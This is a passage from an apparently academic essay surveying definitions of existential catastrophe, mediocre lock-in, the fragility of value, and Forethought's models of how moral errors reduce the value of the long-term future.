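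It is also unclear whether "drastic" refers to the share of value lost or to the amount. Bostrom treats flawed realisation as a catastrophe because persistent inefficiencies add up to a very large loss over an astronomically long future. On his most cautious estimate, in which a billion people live on Earth at any time for a billion years, the future contains 10^16 lives. A permanent shortfall of 1 per cent is then equivalent to losing 10^14 lives, more than ten thousand times the number of people alive now. If a loss that size were drastic, almost every lasting imperfection would be an existential catastrophe. But if only the share counts, a 1 per cent shortfall is not an existential catastrophe, and Maxipok gives no weight to preventing it.

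### Beckstead's objection and Bostrom's reply

In 2013 the philosopher Nick Beckstead accepted most of the astronomical waste argument but rejected its last step. In his view, the vast size of the future may show that its long-run course matters more than anything else, but it does not show that reducing existential risk is the best way to improve that course.

Beckstead distinguished three benefits of a good deed. Curing a child's blindness helps the child directly, and it may also speed up development a little because the child will grow up to be more productive. Occasionally a deed also changes the long-run path of civilisation, which Beckstead called a trajectory change. Thomas Edison mostly sped up development when he made the light bulb, since someone else would have made one soon afterwards. The US Constitution is a better example of a trajectory change, because another group of delegates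 could easily have written a different document, and the one the country adopted became hard to alter. Beckstead counted preventing an existential catastrophe as an extreme trajectory change, though later writers usually reserve the term for other lasting improvements.

To illustrate the objection, suppose that humanity has an 80 per cent chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, and that the future will be worth 0.5 on average if it does. The expected value is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Raising the chance of avoiding catastrophe by one percentage point adds 0.005, while raising the average value of the surviving futures from 0.50 to 0.51 adds 0.008. The better project is the one that adds more value for the same effort, which depends on how hard each one is and how many people are already working on it.

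Beckstead thought people could rarely predict which small changes would last, so he favoured broad measures such as better education, science and government. This is the weakest part of his case. Lasting effects that nobody can foresee are a reason to pursue broad improvements only if those effects are good on average. Beckstead believed they are, but said he had no quantitative argument for it.

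In a reply that Beckstead published with the essay, Bostrom warned that anyone can make a principle safer by weakening it, until it says only that people should maximise expected good and no longer guides them. He also pointed out that existential risk already covers many trajectory changes, including permanent confinement to a "radically suboptimal state". He wrote that the concept is most useful if likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good ones and very bad ones. If they spread out evenly between the two, people would need a more complicated calculation. He saw some reason to expect a sharp division, because many sufficiently good civilisations might approach the optimal track over time. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues against this idea, taking it to mean that a civilisation good enough to achieve 1 per cent of the possible value would go on to achieve 90 per cent.

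Bostrom and Beckstead disagreed less than this exchange may suggest. Bostrom granted that values and global coordination might vary by degrees, and that the long-run outcome might vary with them. Beckstead agreed that the concept of existential risk is more useful the more that civilisations converge on something near the best outcome. Whether they do is partly an empirical question, and neither offered much evidence on it.

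One critic pressed Beckstead for examples. The critic argued that our descendants will be far more capable than we are and will be able to change anything they dislike about their society. The only exception the critic saw was something like a tyrannical constitution with unbeatable enforcement, which already counts as an existential risk. Beckstead admitted that people with good values would detect and repair most flaws, but suggested some that might persist. An early market might distribute the resources of space according to wealth, leaving less for those who would use them well. A constitution might favour certain groups and be amendable only by a large majority that reformers never obtain. People might also keep an inferior technical standard because switching costs too much, though Beckstead thought this could lose only an extremely small fraction of the possible value.

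A few historical changes have lasted longer than any keyboard layout. The geneticist David Reich has found that many caste groups in India have hardly intermarried with their neighbours for thousands of years. A hymn from the second millennium BC already traces the castes to parts of a god's body. Ancient Persia, Greece and Rome had weaker hereditary classes that did not last in the same way, so the Indian outcome may have been avoidable. But a few thousand years is a tiny fraction of the periods over which Bostrom counted lives.

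### Losing expected value

If humanity entered a terrible state with a slim chance of escape, it would be hard to say that its potential had gone for good. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, dealt with such cases by defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of most expected value.

Suppose the future has an expected value of 0.5 until a totalitarian regime takes over the world. Humanity then has a 2 per cent chance of escaping and recovering its old prospects. Otherwise the future will be worth 0.05. The expected value falls by 88 per cent, to 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.059. On this definition, the takeover is a catastrophe as soon as it happens, even if people later escape.

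Under this definition, whether an event is a catastrophe also depends on how good the future was expected to be beforehand. If "most" means more than half, locking in a future is a catastrophe only if the expected value beforehand was more than twice that future's value. For a future worth 0.1, the threshold is 0.2, so an optimist who had expected 0.5 would call the event a catastrophe and a pessimist who had expected 0.15 would not, even though they agree about every detail of the resulting society. This is a particular problem for mediocre futures, because the more likely they were all along, the less expected value humanity loses when one becomes permanent.

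Cotton-Barratt and Ord paired existential risk with existential hope, the chance of something extremely good happening. Securing a permanent future worth 0.6 when people had expected only 0.2 would triple the expected value but rule out the best futures. The same event could therefore be both extremely good news and a lock-in well short of what was possible.

A reader discussing *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* proposed the Toba volcanic eruption as a past existential catastrophe, since by one account it left only about a thousand breeding pairs of humans. Another reader, judging by the modern world, doubted that the eruption had caused the loss of most expected value. The answer depends on when the judgment is made, because a well-informed survivor could reasonably have thought that most expected value had been lost, while people today know that humanity recovered.

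### Dystopias that people want

In *The Precipice*, Ord defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He divided lasting dystopias into undesired ones, which nobody wants; enforced ones, which a small group imposes on everyone else; and desired ones, which most people want. An undesired dystopia might result from competition of the kind Bostrom described. People might want a dystopia because they hold a mistaken ideology or fail to recognise some serious form of injustice. A society could also deliberately replace itself with machines that feel nothing, without realising what it was giving up.

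Desired dystopias are the closest of these to a mediocre lock-in, since nobody has to force them on anyone. However, "dystopia" is a strange name for a happy society, and its members would reject it. Whether they have lost their potential depends on how potential is defined. If it is the best future still open to them, they have lost nothing as long as they could vote for something better, even if they never will. If it also reflects how difficult each future is to reach, they may have lost a great deal. Ord mentioned both definitions without choosing one.

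Ord's rough probabilities leave little room for outcomes between existential catastrophe and a near-best future. He put the chance of existential catastrophe in the next century at one in six, and gave humanity about an even chance of avoiding every such catastrophe and achieving something close to the best future open to it.

Michael Dickens argued in 2020 that this middle ground deserved more attention. In what he called a disappointing future, humanity avoids extinction and dystopia but never realises its potential. In his main example, which extends present trends, about ten billion people live on Earth, free from poverty and somewhat happier than today, but they never settle another planet. Wild animals go on suffering in vast numbers. Dickens accepted that this might technically be an existential catastrophe. But people working to reduce existential risk almost always concentrate on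 extinction and sudden disasters, and he thought a separate name would help them notice other failures.

To illustrate the stakes, Dickens supposed that humanity is equally likely to go extinct, stay on Earth forever, or settle the galaxy, and that settling the galaxy would be a trillion times better than staying. He concluded that eliminating the chance of staying on Earth is a trillion times more valuable than eliminating the chance of extinction. This assumes, as he noted in a footnote, that humanity would stay on Earth if saved from extinction. If half of the probability removed from extinction went to settling the galaxy instead, eliminating the chance of staying would be only about twice as valuable as eliminating the chance of extinction.

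Dickens then looked for estimates of how likely disappointing futures are, and found very few. Three people, including himself, had published probabilities of 50, 10 and 20 per cent that intelligence from Earth would settle the whole galaxy. One of them, Pablo Stafforini, later wrote that his answers deserved very little weight. Dickens also polled an online group interested in effective altruism, and twelve people replied. On average they gave humanity a 19 per cent chance of achieving its potential and a 39 per cent chance of surviving without a dystopia but never achieving it, which would leave 42 per cent for existential catastrophe. Answers to every question ranged from 0.1 per cent or less to 90 per cent or more.

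Twelve volunteers who disagree this much cannot establish how likely a disappointing future is. Dickens needed only the weaker claim that such futures are not far less likely than existential catastrophe, and his own figures were consistent with it. But he gave only a one in three chance that extra work on disappointing futures would do more good than extra work on existential risk. He asked why anyone today should be able to bring about something better if future people who want it cannot. One possible answer was that civilisation becomes harder to redirect as it grows.

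### Measuring the loss without a threshold

Ord took a different approach in 2023, representing the future as a curve. If v(t) is the value of what is happening at time t, and humanity lasts until time T, the value of the whole future is the area under the curve:

V = ∫₀ᵀ v(t) dt.

He described four ways to change the curve. An advancement brings everything forward by a fixed period, and a speed-up makes everything happen faster. A gain raises the curve by a fixed amount, and an enhancement multiplies its height by a fixed factor.

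Suppose that humanity will last for 10,000 centuries, each worth 1 except the first, which is worth 0.1. If the end date is fixed, advancing everything by a century replaces the poor first century with another good one at the end, a benefit of 0.9. If the end also comes a century earlier, humanity skips the first century and loses 0.1. Doubling the pace of progress gets humanity through the poor period in half the time, which is worth 0.45. A permanent gain of 0.01 per century adds 100 in total, and a 1 per cent enhancement of every century's value adds almost the same. If later centuries were worth 1,000 each, the gain would still add 100, but the enhancement would add about 100,000.

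A lasting mediocre future is the reverse of an enhancement. If its value at every moment is 0.6 times that of the best feasible future, 40 per cent of the total is lost, and this can be calculated without deciding whether the loss is drastic. The model assumes that the value of a future is the sum of the values of its moments. Someone who thinks that the shape of history matters, or that more of the same good eventually adds less, would need a different calculation.

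### Where each definition draws the line

Greaves (2024), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, compared definitions based on how things actually turn out with definitions based on prospects. A world dictatorship that happens to collapse after a decade would not be an existential catastrophe under the first kind of definition, however hopeless things seemed at the time, but it could be one under the second.

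Definitions based on prospects also need to specify which probabilities to use. Bostrom noted in 2002 that finding fossils of complex life on another planet would be bad news, because it would suggest that life often gets that far and that whatever stops civilisations from spreading through space may still lie ahead of us. The discovery would lower a reasonable person's estimate of the future's value, but digging up the fossils would do no damage. Greaves suggests using imaging, which moves the probability of each possible history to the most similar history in which the event occurs. This measures how good the future would be if the event happened, rather than how good it looks to someone who learns that it has happened.

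Greaves also suggests, without claiming a watertight argument, that losing "potential" is best understood as losing expected value. If so, citizens who are free to leave their mediocre society but almost certainly never will may have lost most of their potential after all.

The table applies the definitions to permanent futures worth 60, 10 and 1 per cent of the best feasible one. It assumes that humanity has reached technological maturity and that a near-best future was possible beforehand. The only numerical threshold in these definitions is "most", so several answers depend on how one reads words such as "drastically" and "small".

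| Definition | 60 per cent | 10 per cent | 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2002: drastic and permanent loss of potential | No | Probably | Yes |
| Bostrom, 2013: only a small part of possible value realised | No | Probably | Yes |
| Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015: loss of most expected value | No | Only if the earlier expectation was above 20 per cent | Only if it was above 2 per cent |
| Ord, 2020: destruction of potential | No | Probably, if nothing much better remains open | Yes, if nothing much better remains open |
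| Dickens, 2020: potential never realised | Perhaps disappointing | Disappointing | Disappointing |
| Ord, 2023: area under the curve | No threshold; 40 per cent lost | No threshold; 90 per cent lost | No threshold; 99 per cent lost |
| Greaves, 2024: loss of expected value, using imaging | No, if losing most of it is the test | As for 2015 | As for 2015 |

A future worth 60 per cent of the best possible one is not a catastrophe under any of these definitions, although humanity has permanently lost two-fifths of what it could have had. A future worth 1 per cent is a catastrophe under most of them, but many people find this counterintuitive. A reader of Dickens's essay imagined billions of years of life throughout the universe, flourishing beyond anything people can now conceive, but worth less than 1 per cent of the best possible future. The reader felt it was wrong to say that an existential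 catastrophe had come before all that good.

Other critics objected to defining existential risk by lost value at all. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued that this ties the field to one group's ideas of a good future. They wanted researchers to study the risks separately from the ethics of extinction and of different forms of society. A post called *Existential risk is badly named and leads to narrow focus* proposed splitting the category into extinction, collapse, plateauing and flawed realisation, arguing that many more moral theories give reasons to prevent the first two than the other two. People could then disagree about whether a permanent common-sense utopia is a flawed realisation without reopening the question of whether to prevent human extinction.

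## Whether small moral errors lose most of the value of the future, 2009 to 2025

A common-sense utopia, whose people are happy, free and at peace, can be mediocre only if it lacks something of great value that they overlooked or never cared about. Several writers have argued that such mistakes are easy to make, and that a single one could lose most of the future's potential value. Prosperous and peaceful futures will often be mediocre if these writers are right, but most will be close to the best possible if small moral errors lose only a little value.

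### A mind without boredom

The best-known version of the argument warns about artificial minds. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagined a powerful mind with almost every human value except boredom, the wish not to keep doing the same thing. Such a mind might find the single best experience and replay it everywhere it could reach until the end of time. Yudkowsky thought this future would be worth almost nothing, even though each replay would be as good as the first.

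Two companion examples leave out other things. One mind wants the feelings that people most enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real, so it feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. Another makes real discoveries but has no experiences, so nobody enjoys them. Yudkowsky said he was unsure whether the second kind of mind is possible.

Yudkowsky argued that an intelligent agent need not get bored as humans do, so it might not see endless repetition as pointless. An efficient agent explores for a while, because it may find something better, and then settles on the best option it has found. People also want novelty for its own sake, a taste that evolution happened to give them. A mind without this taste makes no mistake by its own standards, so more intelligence would not give it the taste.

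Yudkowsky wrote that "a single blow and all value shatters", but added that only some blows would do this. In another post from the same period, he put sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top of a list of qualities whose loss would eliminate most of the future's expected value.

All these imagined futures are worth close to nothing, so they are existential catastrophes under most definitions philosophers have proposed. The argument matters for mediocre futures only if it also applies to smaller mistakes by people whose values are mostly sound.

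### Which errors, and how hard anyone pursues them

Yudkowsky's examples each set a whole component of value to zero. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, objected that such examples are little evidence about smaller errors. Grace compared values to human faces, which are "fragile" in the same way, since a picture without a nose no longer looks like a normal face. But programs that learn from many photographs almost never leave out the nose. A child drawing from memory might, just as someone writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom. Grace argued that a system that learned values from examples would be more likely to end up with a slightly different concept of justice, or to value satisfaction a little too highly compared with joy. Grace could not describe any slight difference of this kind that would be a disaster.

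Undervaluing something slightly can do far less damage than leaving it out. Suppose a society divides its resources between discovery and friendship, and the value of the result is the square root of the product of the two shares. An even split is best, and is worth √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5. If planners slightly undervalue discovery and give it 40 per cent, the value falls to √(0.4 × 0.6), or about 0.49, a loss of 2 per cent. If they forget discovery altogether, its share is zero and so is the value of the result.

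Yudkowsky thought that small errors could be ruinous too. Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism* (2024) quotes a remark that if someone took an exact, thousand-byte specification of worthwhile happiness and began to mutate it, the value of the resulting future would fall rapidly. The closest thing Carlsmith had seen to a formal argument for this was "extremal Goodhart", a variant of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it.

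The argument assumes a true measure of value and a slightly wrong one that agree closely about familiar options. An agent with modest powers chooses among those options, so using the wrong measure does little harm. A far more powerful agent searches a much larger space, including many arrangements nobody considered when comparing the two measures. If the measures no longer agree about these, a high score on the wrong one is no evidence of true value. One should then expect the highest-scoring option to be about as good as a random arrangement of matter, which is worth very little.

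Carlsmith did not think this proved that values must be exactly right. Someone still has to explain when and why the two measures diverge. But the argument exposes a gap in Grace's comparison, because a program that draws ordinary faces is not searching every possible image for the most face-like one. Even if it draws ordinary faces reliably, it could produce something strange if it did that search.

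If the argument had no limits, it would also apply between people. Some of Carlsmith's friends see nothing wrong with repeating the best experience or living inside an experience machine, which on Yudkowsky's account would make them a threat to nearly all value. Two utilitarians with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure would each find the other's ideal universe almost worthless. Carlsmith called this line of thought an even deeper atheism, which ends in trusting only one's present self. He thought plenty of people would do far better with the future than this reasoning implies.

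In a second 2024 essay, Carlsmith separated two claims. The first is that people who start out slightly different will still have different values after long reflection. The second is that slightly different values lead to very different futures when agents pursue them with great intensity. The conclusion that another person's ideal future would be almost worthless to you requires both claims, but Carlsmith guessed that slightly different versions of one person would often reach the same values.

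The second claim has exceptions as well. Someone who wants at least one paperclip is content with a universe that someone else has filled with paperclips. People who care mainly about preventing suffering have little to fear from a random arrangement of matter, because it doesn't suffer. An agent that gives even a little weight to what others want may leave them with much of what they value, provided their wants take few resources to satisfy.

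Another uncertainty is how intensely anyone would pursue their values. Grace's readers also disagreed about what counts as a "slight" difference in values. One pointed out that two concepts may seem close to people but be far apart in a machine's representation of the world.

### What could be wrong with a common-sense utopia

In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill consider how good the future would be if people tried no harder than they do today to bring about the best outcome, whatever that turns out to be. Yudkowsky and Carlsmith were discussing what happens when a powerful agent aims at slightly the wrong target. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry about a world in which hardly anyone is trying to reach the best outcome, and a common-sense utopia could be like this without anyone pursuing a mistaken goal with superhuman intensity. Doubts about extreme optimisation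 therefore do not answer their concern.

They begin by comparing the present with the past. Since the invention of farming, most people have lived in societies that practised slavery, subjugated women or punished criminals with great cruelty, and often even the victims did not see that these things were wrong. People with many different moral outlooks see something comparable today. Opponents of abortion point to more than 70 million abortions a year, cosmopolitans to the millions of children who die of preventable diseases, and defenders of animals to the tens of billions kept in misery on farms. These outlooks contradict one another, so the world cannot be as bad as all of them together imply. But a society can clearly do something terrible even when it is rich and its members approve of it.

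More wealth and knowledge might cure such faults. Moorhouse and MacAskill use the term "easygoing liberalism" for the view that the future is at least mostly great if people can live as they wish, in great abundance. They describe several ways in which such a future might fall short of that.

Population size is the simplest example. A hundred billion people is a tiny fraction of the number that the resources of other galaxies could support. If extra happy lives make the world better, a society that stays small loses almost all the value its future could have had. Its members will not feel the loss, because a larger population would not make any of them better off.

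Growth is not a safe choice either. On the total view, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, 1,000 billion people with 2 units of wellbeing each are twice as good as 10 billion people with 100 units each (2,000 billion units against 1,000 billion). A critical-level view subtracts some minimum from each person's wellbeing before adding, so a new life improves the world only if its wellbeing exceeds that minimum. With a minimum of 5, the smaller population is worth 950 billion units and the larger one minus 3,000 billion. A society that grew this way to satisfy the total view would therefore be worse, on the critical-level view, than a world with no people.

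Digital beings raise similar difficulties. Common-sense utopia by definition contains little suffering among non-biological minds, but their lives could still be much worse than they might have been, for instance if the law treated them as software that people own. Owning them may be wrong even if they enjoy their work, and if switching one off counts as a death, there would be an enormous number of deaths. If the law instead gave them full rights and votes, they could soon outvote humans, because they could multiply much faster. Anyone who thinks distinctively human values matter might then think that nearly everything worthwhile had been lost.

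Theories of wellbeing disagree about what makes a life go well: pleasant experience, getting what one wants, or a list of goods such as knowledge and friendship. The disagreement makes little practical difference today, because money, health and education usually help on all three accounts. But a civilisation that could design minds might have to choose between them, because it could create beings in permanent bliss with no friends, knowledge or freedom. If only experience matters, a civilisation of scholars and lovers would waste resources that could have supported far more bliss. But the blissful lives would be nearly worthless if friendship and understanding matter in themselves.

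The allocation of space also matters. The first waves of settlement may claim nearly all the resources that will ever be within reach, since whoever arrives first at a star may be able to hold it permanently. Under a first-come, first-served rule, a few people especially willing to grab resources could own most of the universe. Dividing space equally among everyone alive would give many galaxies to people with no use for them, particularly if the law restricted trade. Some environmentalists would prefer to leave most of space untouched, which others would consider a waste.

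Forethought's list also includes the discount rate, the rate at which people value benefits less just because they come later. Suppose that people in 2100 value benefits in each year 2 per cent less than those in the year before. They would accept losing 0.5 units of value in every year from 2300 onward to gain 1 extra unit in 2100, because the whole loss, after discounting, comes to about 0.44 units. Over a million years, they would lose nearly 500,000 units.

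Ordinary caution does not resolve these cases, because giving digital minds too few rights or too many could be disastrous. Moorhouse and MacAskill also think that people underestimate the distance to the best futures for the same reason they expect a pay rise to bring lasting happiness. People imagine having what they lack now and assume that little else would then need to improve. People in a future society might not feel that anything was missing, because they could engineer their own and their children's preferences to be content with what they had.

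Listing possible flaws does not establish that any of them is real. Someone who thinks a hundred billion wonderful lives are enough will deny that an unsettled galaxy is a flaw. But the examples do show that material abundance leaves these questions open, and that a wrong answer to one of them would lose a great deal of value if it mattered as much as some moral views imply.

### Value as a product

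Moorhouse and MacAskill propose a simple model of how a few such errors could combine. Each issue is a factor between 0 and 1, and the value of the future is the product of the factors. One example has six factors: 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is only 0.021, because of the single 0.03.

If the value of a future is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the mean value is 0.5⁵, or 0.031. Three-quarters of futures are worth less than 0.034. The model uses the 99.9th centile, 0.48, as the best feasible future. A future is mostly great if it reaches half of this, about 0.24, and only about 1.6 per cent of futures do. Scoring roughly 0.75 on every factor would be enough, as would scoring 0.9 on four and 0.37 on the fifth.

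Moorhouse and MacAskill usually set the benchmark at the 99.99th centile, which would be 0.64 here. By that benchmark, only about 0.6 per cent of futures would be mostly great.

The model rests on analogies with individual lives. A person's wealth seems to depend on many factors that multiply together, so people who do well on all of them end up far richer than those who do well on most. Similarly, someone with good health, work and friends but severe depression may have a life closer to average than to the best. But factors in a society need not behave like factors in a single life. Two of the model's assumptions also have a large effect on its results.

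One assumption is that the five factors are independent. They might instead be correlated, since a society that reasons carefully might get most of them right. If they are perfectly correlated, the future is worth x⁵, where x is their common score. The mean is then 1/6, more than five times as high as before, and about 13 per cent of futures are worth more than half the value at the new 99.9th centile. In the discussion of *How hard to achieve is eutopia*, Moorhouse noted that correlation can greatly increase the expected value of the future without improving the expected score on any factor.

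The other assumption is that each factor is as likely to be close to 0 as close to 1. This again raises Grace's question of how large the errors are. If a typical moral mistake reduces a factor's value by at most half, the scores should range from 0.5 to 1, and the results are quite different even if the factors are independent.

| Five factors | Mean | 99.9th centile (benchmark) | Worth under a tenth of the benchmark | Between a tenth and a half | Over half |
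|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, from 0 to 1 | 0.031 | 0.48 | 81% | 18% | 1.6% |
| Perfectly correlated, from 0 to 1 | 0.167 | 0.995 | 63% | 24% | 13% |
| Independent, from 0.5 to 1 | 0.237 | 0.71 | Under 1% | 86% | 14% |

Mostly-great futures are a minority in every row, but the typical outcome varies. When errors can bring a factor close to zero, most futures lose over nine-tenths of the available value, which Bostrom would probably call a flawed realisation and therefore an existential catastrophe. When errors are milder, the typical future is worth about a third of the best feasible one, a middle range that fits the older definitions poorly. Mediocre lock-in is most useful as a separate idea if moral errors are common but moderate.

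The model also excludes futures that are worse than nothing, since a product of positive numbers is always positive. This is a serious omission, because a civilisation that filled the galaxies with suffering animals or mistreated digital minds could be worth much less than 0, and making it larger would then make it worse. Allowing negative factors doesn't repair the model, because the product of two negative factors is positive, so cruelty and injustice would cancel out. A better model would need to count harms separately. It would also change the advice, because the current model treats giving a civilisation more power or room to grow as an improvement, even though doing so could be disastrous.

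Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, raised another difficulty in the same discussion. If value depends on a great many factors, most of them will still be wrong after any reform. Going from a ten-billionth of the best possible value to a billionth is a tenfold improvement, but gains almost nothing compared with protecting a future that would otherwise turn out well.

MacAskill answered that this depends on the number of factors, and that it is true with a hundred but may not be with five. In the five-factor model, raising one factor from an average of 0.5 to a guaranteed 1 increases the expected value of the future from 0.031 to 0.062. If society already has the other four exactly right, the same reform increases it from 0.5 to 1, a gain sixteen times as large. On this account, correcting a serious flaw is most valuable when it is the last one in an otherwise excellent society.

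### Fussy and easygoing views

The product model assumes that value works in a certain way, so Moorhouse and MacAskill also ask which general views about value would make mostly-great futures common. They assume that humanity survives and that nobody tries harder than people do today to achieve the best outcome as such. A moral view is fussy if mostly-great futures are very unlikely under those conditions, with a probability below 1 per cent, for example. The more likely such futures are, the more easygoing the view is.

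This does not depend on objective moral facts. MacAskill suggests that people who don't believe in such facts can replace "the correct moral view" with the preferences they would have after an ideal process of reflection.

The most important factor is how much more value a civilisation can create with more resources. On an unbounded linear view, of which total utilitarianism is the standard example, twice the resources can produce twice the value, without limit. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of what was possible. Filling every reachable galaxy would not be enough either, because some uses of matter and energy may produce far more value than others. A civilisation would have to devote most of its resources to something close to the best use, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

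Linear views imply that a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is much more valuable than a guaranteed common-sense utopia around one star. This unattractive implication is one reason to think that value has an upper limit.

Even if the value of the whole universe has an upper limit, humanity's contribution to that value is still almost proportional to what humanity achieves. The universe is enormous and probably contains many other civilisations, so humanity can change its total value only slightly. Over such a small range, a curve that levels off gradually is close to a straight line. If humanity achieves half of what it could, it therefore adds almost exactly half as much value, as on a linear view.

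To escape this, the limit has to apply to the difference that humanity makes, whatever exists elsewhere. It also has to be low enough that humanity could get close to it. Suppose that g is the number of star systems full of good things, with each as good as one common-sense utopia, and that their value is

u(g) = 1 − 2^(−g).

One common-sense utopia is worth 0.5, two are worth 0.75, and ten are worth more than 0.999. This looks easygoing only if one ignores the possibility that some star systems are bad.

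If goods and bads count separately, the value of a future with g good systems and b equally bad ones is u(g) − u(b). If a civilisation settled all 10²² stars within reach and went wrong around just one of them, the goods would be worth almost exactly 1 and the bads would count for 0.5, leaving a value of 0.5. So one bad system in 10²² is enough to stop the future from being mostly great. This is the same proportion as a world with $400 trillion of wealth spending four-millionths of a cent on something bad. Most people also think that the worst suffering is worse than the greatest happiness is good, and if so, an even smaller proportion would be enough.

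Alternatively, one can subtract the bads from the goods first, so that the value is u(g − b) whenever the goods outweigh the bads. The table compares the two methods with a linear view. It assumes that all good systems are equally good and scales the results so that a universe full of them is worth 1.

| Future | Linear | Bounded, goods and bads separate | Bounded, goods and bads combined |
|---|---|---|---|
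| One common-sense utopia, nothing elsewhere | 10⁻²² | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All stars settled, one of them bad | Almost 1 | 0.5 | Almost 1 |
| All stars settled, a tenth of them bad | 0.8 | Almost 0 | Almost 1 |
| Good and bad stars in exact balance | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same balance, plus one common-sense utopia | 10⁻²² | Almost 0 | 0.5 |

The last column is the only one in which neither small size nor a few flaws would cost a future most of its value. On the linear view, a small civilisation is nearly worthless, but a few terrible places do little to reduce the value of a large one. If goods and bads are counted separately, a civilisation can easily be large enough, but it is almost impossible for it to be free enough of bads.

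That second kind of fussiness depends partly on the benchmark, which is the best feasible future and need not be perfect. If a civilisation spread over 10²² stars would practically always include some places where things go badly, the best feasible future would probably include them too, and other futures would be compared with a lower standard. Small civilisations also have fewer places where things can go wrong. Whether mostly-great futures are rare on this view therefore depends on both the axiology and how often a future society would eliminate nearly every serious harm.

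The table's last two rows show a problem with combining goods and bads. When the two are combined, a universe with millions of galaxies of misery and a matching amount of happiness has the same value as extinction, but adding one pleasant star system makes it mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this scale-tipping and find it hard to believe that such a small change could matter so much.

Any view that limits how much the difference humanity makes can count also has trouble ranking risky plans. Suppose the rest of the universe is equally likely to be worth 0 or 10. One plan adds 5 in either case, so the universe ends up worth 5 or 15. A rival plan adds 15 in the first case and subtracts 4 in the second, so the universe ends up worth 15 or 6. The rival is better for the universe, since it offers the same chance of 15 and otherwise 6 instead of 5. But if no positive difference can count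 for more than 5, the first plan is worth 5 and the rival only (5 − 4)/2, or 0.5. The view therefore ranks the worse plan higher, which violates stochastic dominance.

Very bad futures complicate this further. If there is also a limit on how bad things can get, a vast amount of extra suffering hardly counts in a world already close to that limit, and an even chance of putting things right could justify risking that suffering. If there is no such limit, the worst futures are far worse than the best are good. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, the best feasible future has a value of 1 and the worst has a value of −10,000. A 1 in 10,000 chance of the worst would then cancel out a near-certainty of the best, and extinction would start to look attractive.

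### The case for being easygoing

Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that easygoing views make up a narrow and rather implausible part of the range of views. Someone who holds an easygoing view has a better reply than their summary suggests.

The scale for measuring futures is built from choices between gambles, so when people refuse to give up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a 10 per cent chance of the best future, their refusal is part of the evidence for where the utopia belongs on the scale. They might add that an empty galaxy wrongs nobody, and that once a hundred billion people have wonderful lives, additional wonderful lives matter less and less. On that view, most items on the list of hidden flaws are not flaws, and the product model multiplies factors that have little to do with value.

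Freedom also offers some protection against mistakes. In a society where people live in many different ways, an error about wellbeing will affect only some communities. Suppose this variety makes three of the five factors in the product model average out at 0.5, while the other two still vary between 0 and 1. The mean value of the future stays at 0.031, but no future can now be worth more than 0.125, about a quarter of the original benchmark. If value is linear, variety therefore prevents both the best and the worst outcomes and makes a mediocre future more likely. It helps the easygoing liberal's case only if value also has an upper limit, because then it is enough for some communities to get things right.

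The liberal therefore needs a bounded view but could choose one without scale-tipping. In the discussion of *How hard to achieve is eutopia*, a reader called OscarD proposed multiplying people's average wellbeing by a function of their number that flattens out as the population grows. If happiness and misery balance across a million galaxies, the average is about zero, and one more happy star system barely changes it, so the future remains close to worthless. MacAskill replied that the philosopher Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed such a theory and agreed that it avoids the problem. But it would still have to apply only to the difference humanity makes, and it would probably still imply that near-term extinction would be very good. Its evaluation of one group of people could also depend on how many others exist far away.

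These objections count against easygoing views but do not refute them. Linear views face objections too, including their preference for a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future. Philosophers have proved that no theory of population ethics can satisfy every principle that seems obvious, so every theory has some odd consequence. Easygoing views may make up only a small part of the range of possible axiologies, but that does not make them improbable, just as the number of wrong answers to a sum does not make the right one unlikely. How much confidence each view deserves, and how to act without knowing which is right, are separate problems.

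The liberal could also reject the scale itself, which assumes that all prospects can be ranked. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this assumption very substantive. If a small, contented society on Earth cannot be ranked against a civilisation of strange minds across the galaxies, settling permanently for the small society would not mean choosing the worse future. But its citizens could not call it mostly great either. They could still compare it with similar societies, such as an equally small one with fairer laws or kinder treatment of its digital minds, and permanently failing to become that society would be a loss.

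## Judging futures when the right moral view is unknown, 2013 to 2025

A permanent common-sense utopia could be close to the best future available or worth almost nothing by comparison, depending on which moral view is right. Because nobody knows which view is right, some philosophers argue that people should put off permanent decisions until they understand value better. Others try to combine the rival views into a single ranking of futures that people can use now.

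### Mistakes nobody has noticed

In his 2013 paper, Bostrom wrote that our present ideas of value may be confused, and that we may not yet be able to imagine the best outcomes. He concluded that it is very valuable to preserve, and if possible improve, humanity's ability to recognise value and act on it. He offered this as a reason to prevent existential catastrophe, since extinction would end that ability. It is also a reason not to make a pleasant society permanent, because its citizens might learn of something better and be unable to pursue it.

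Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, argued that our own society is probably already committing a moral catastrophe, meaning serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many of its members share responsibility. Nearly every past society has been guilty of one, usually without knowing it. The Romans, for example, thought themselves civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, but they still owned slaves and crucified people. Although we know how much moral progress has been made since then, we are no better placed than the Romans were to see how much is still needed.

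Williams's second argument is about probability. Suppose someone is 95 per cent confident that each of 15 of their country's practices, such as its use of prisons or its treatment of animals, is not a moral catastrophe. If the 15 judgements are independent, the chance that all of them are right is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46 per cent, so it is more likely than not that at least one of the practices is a catastrophe.

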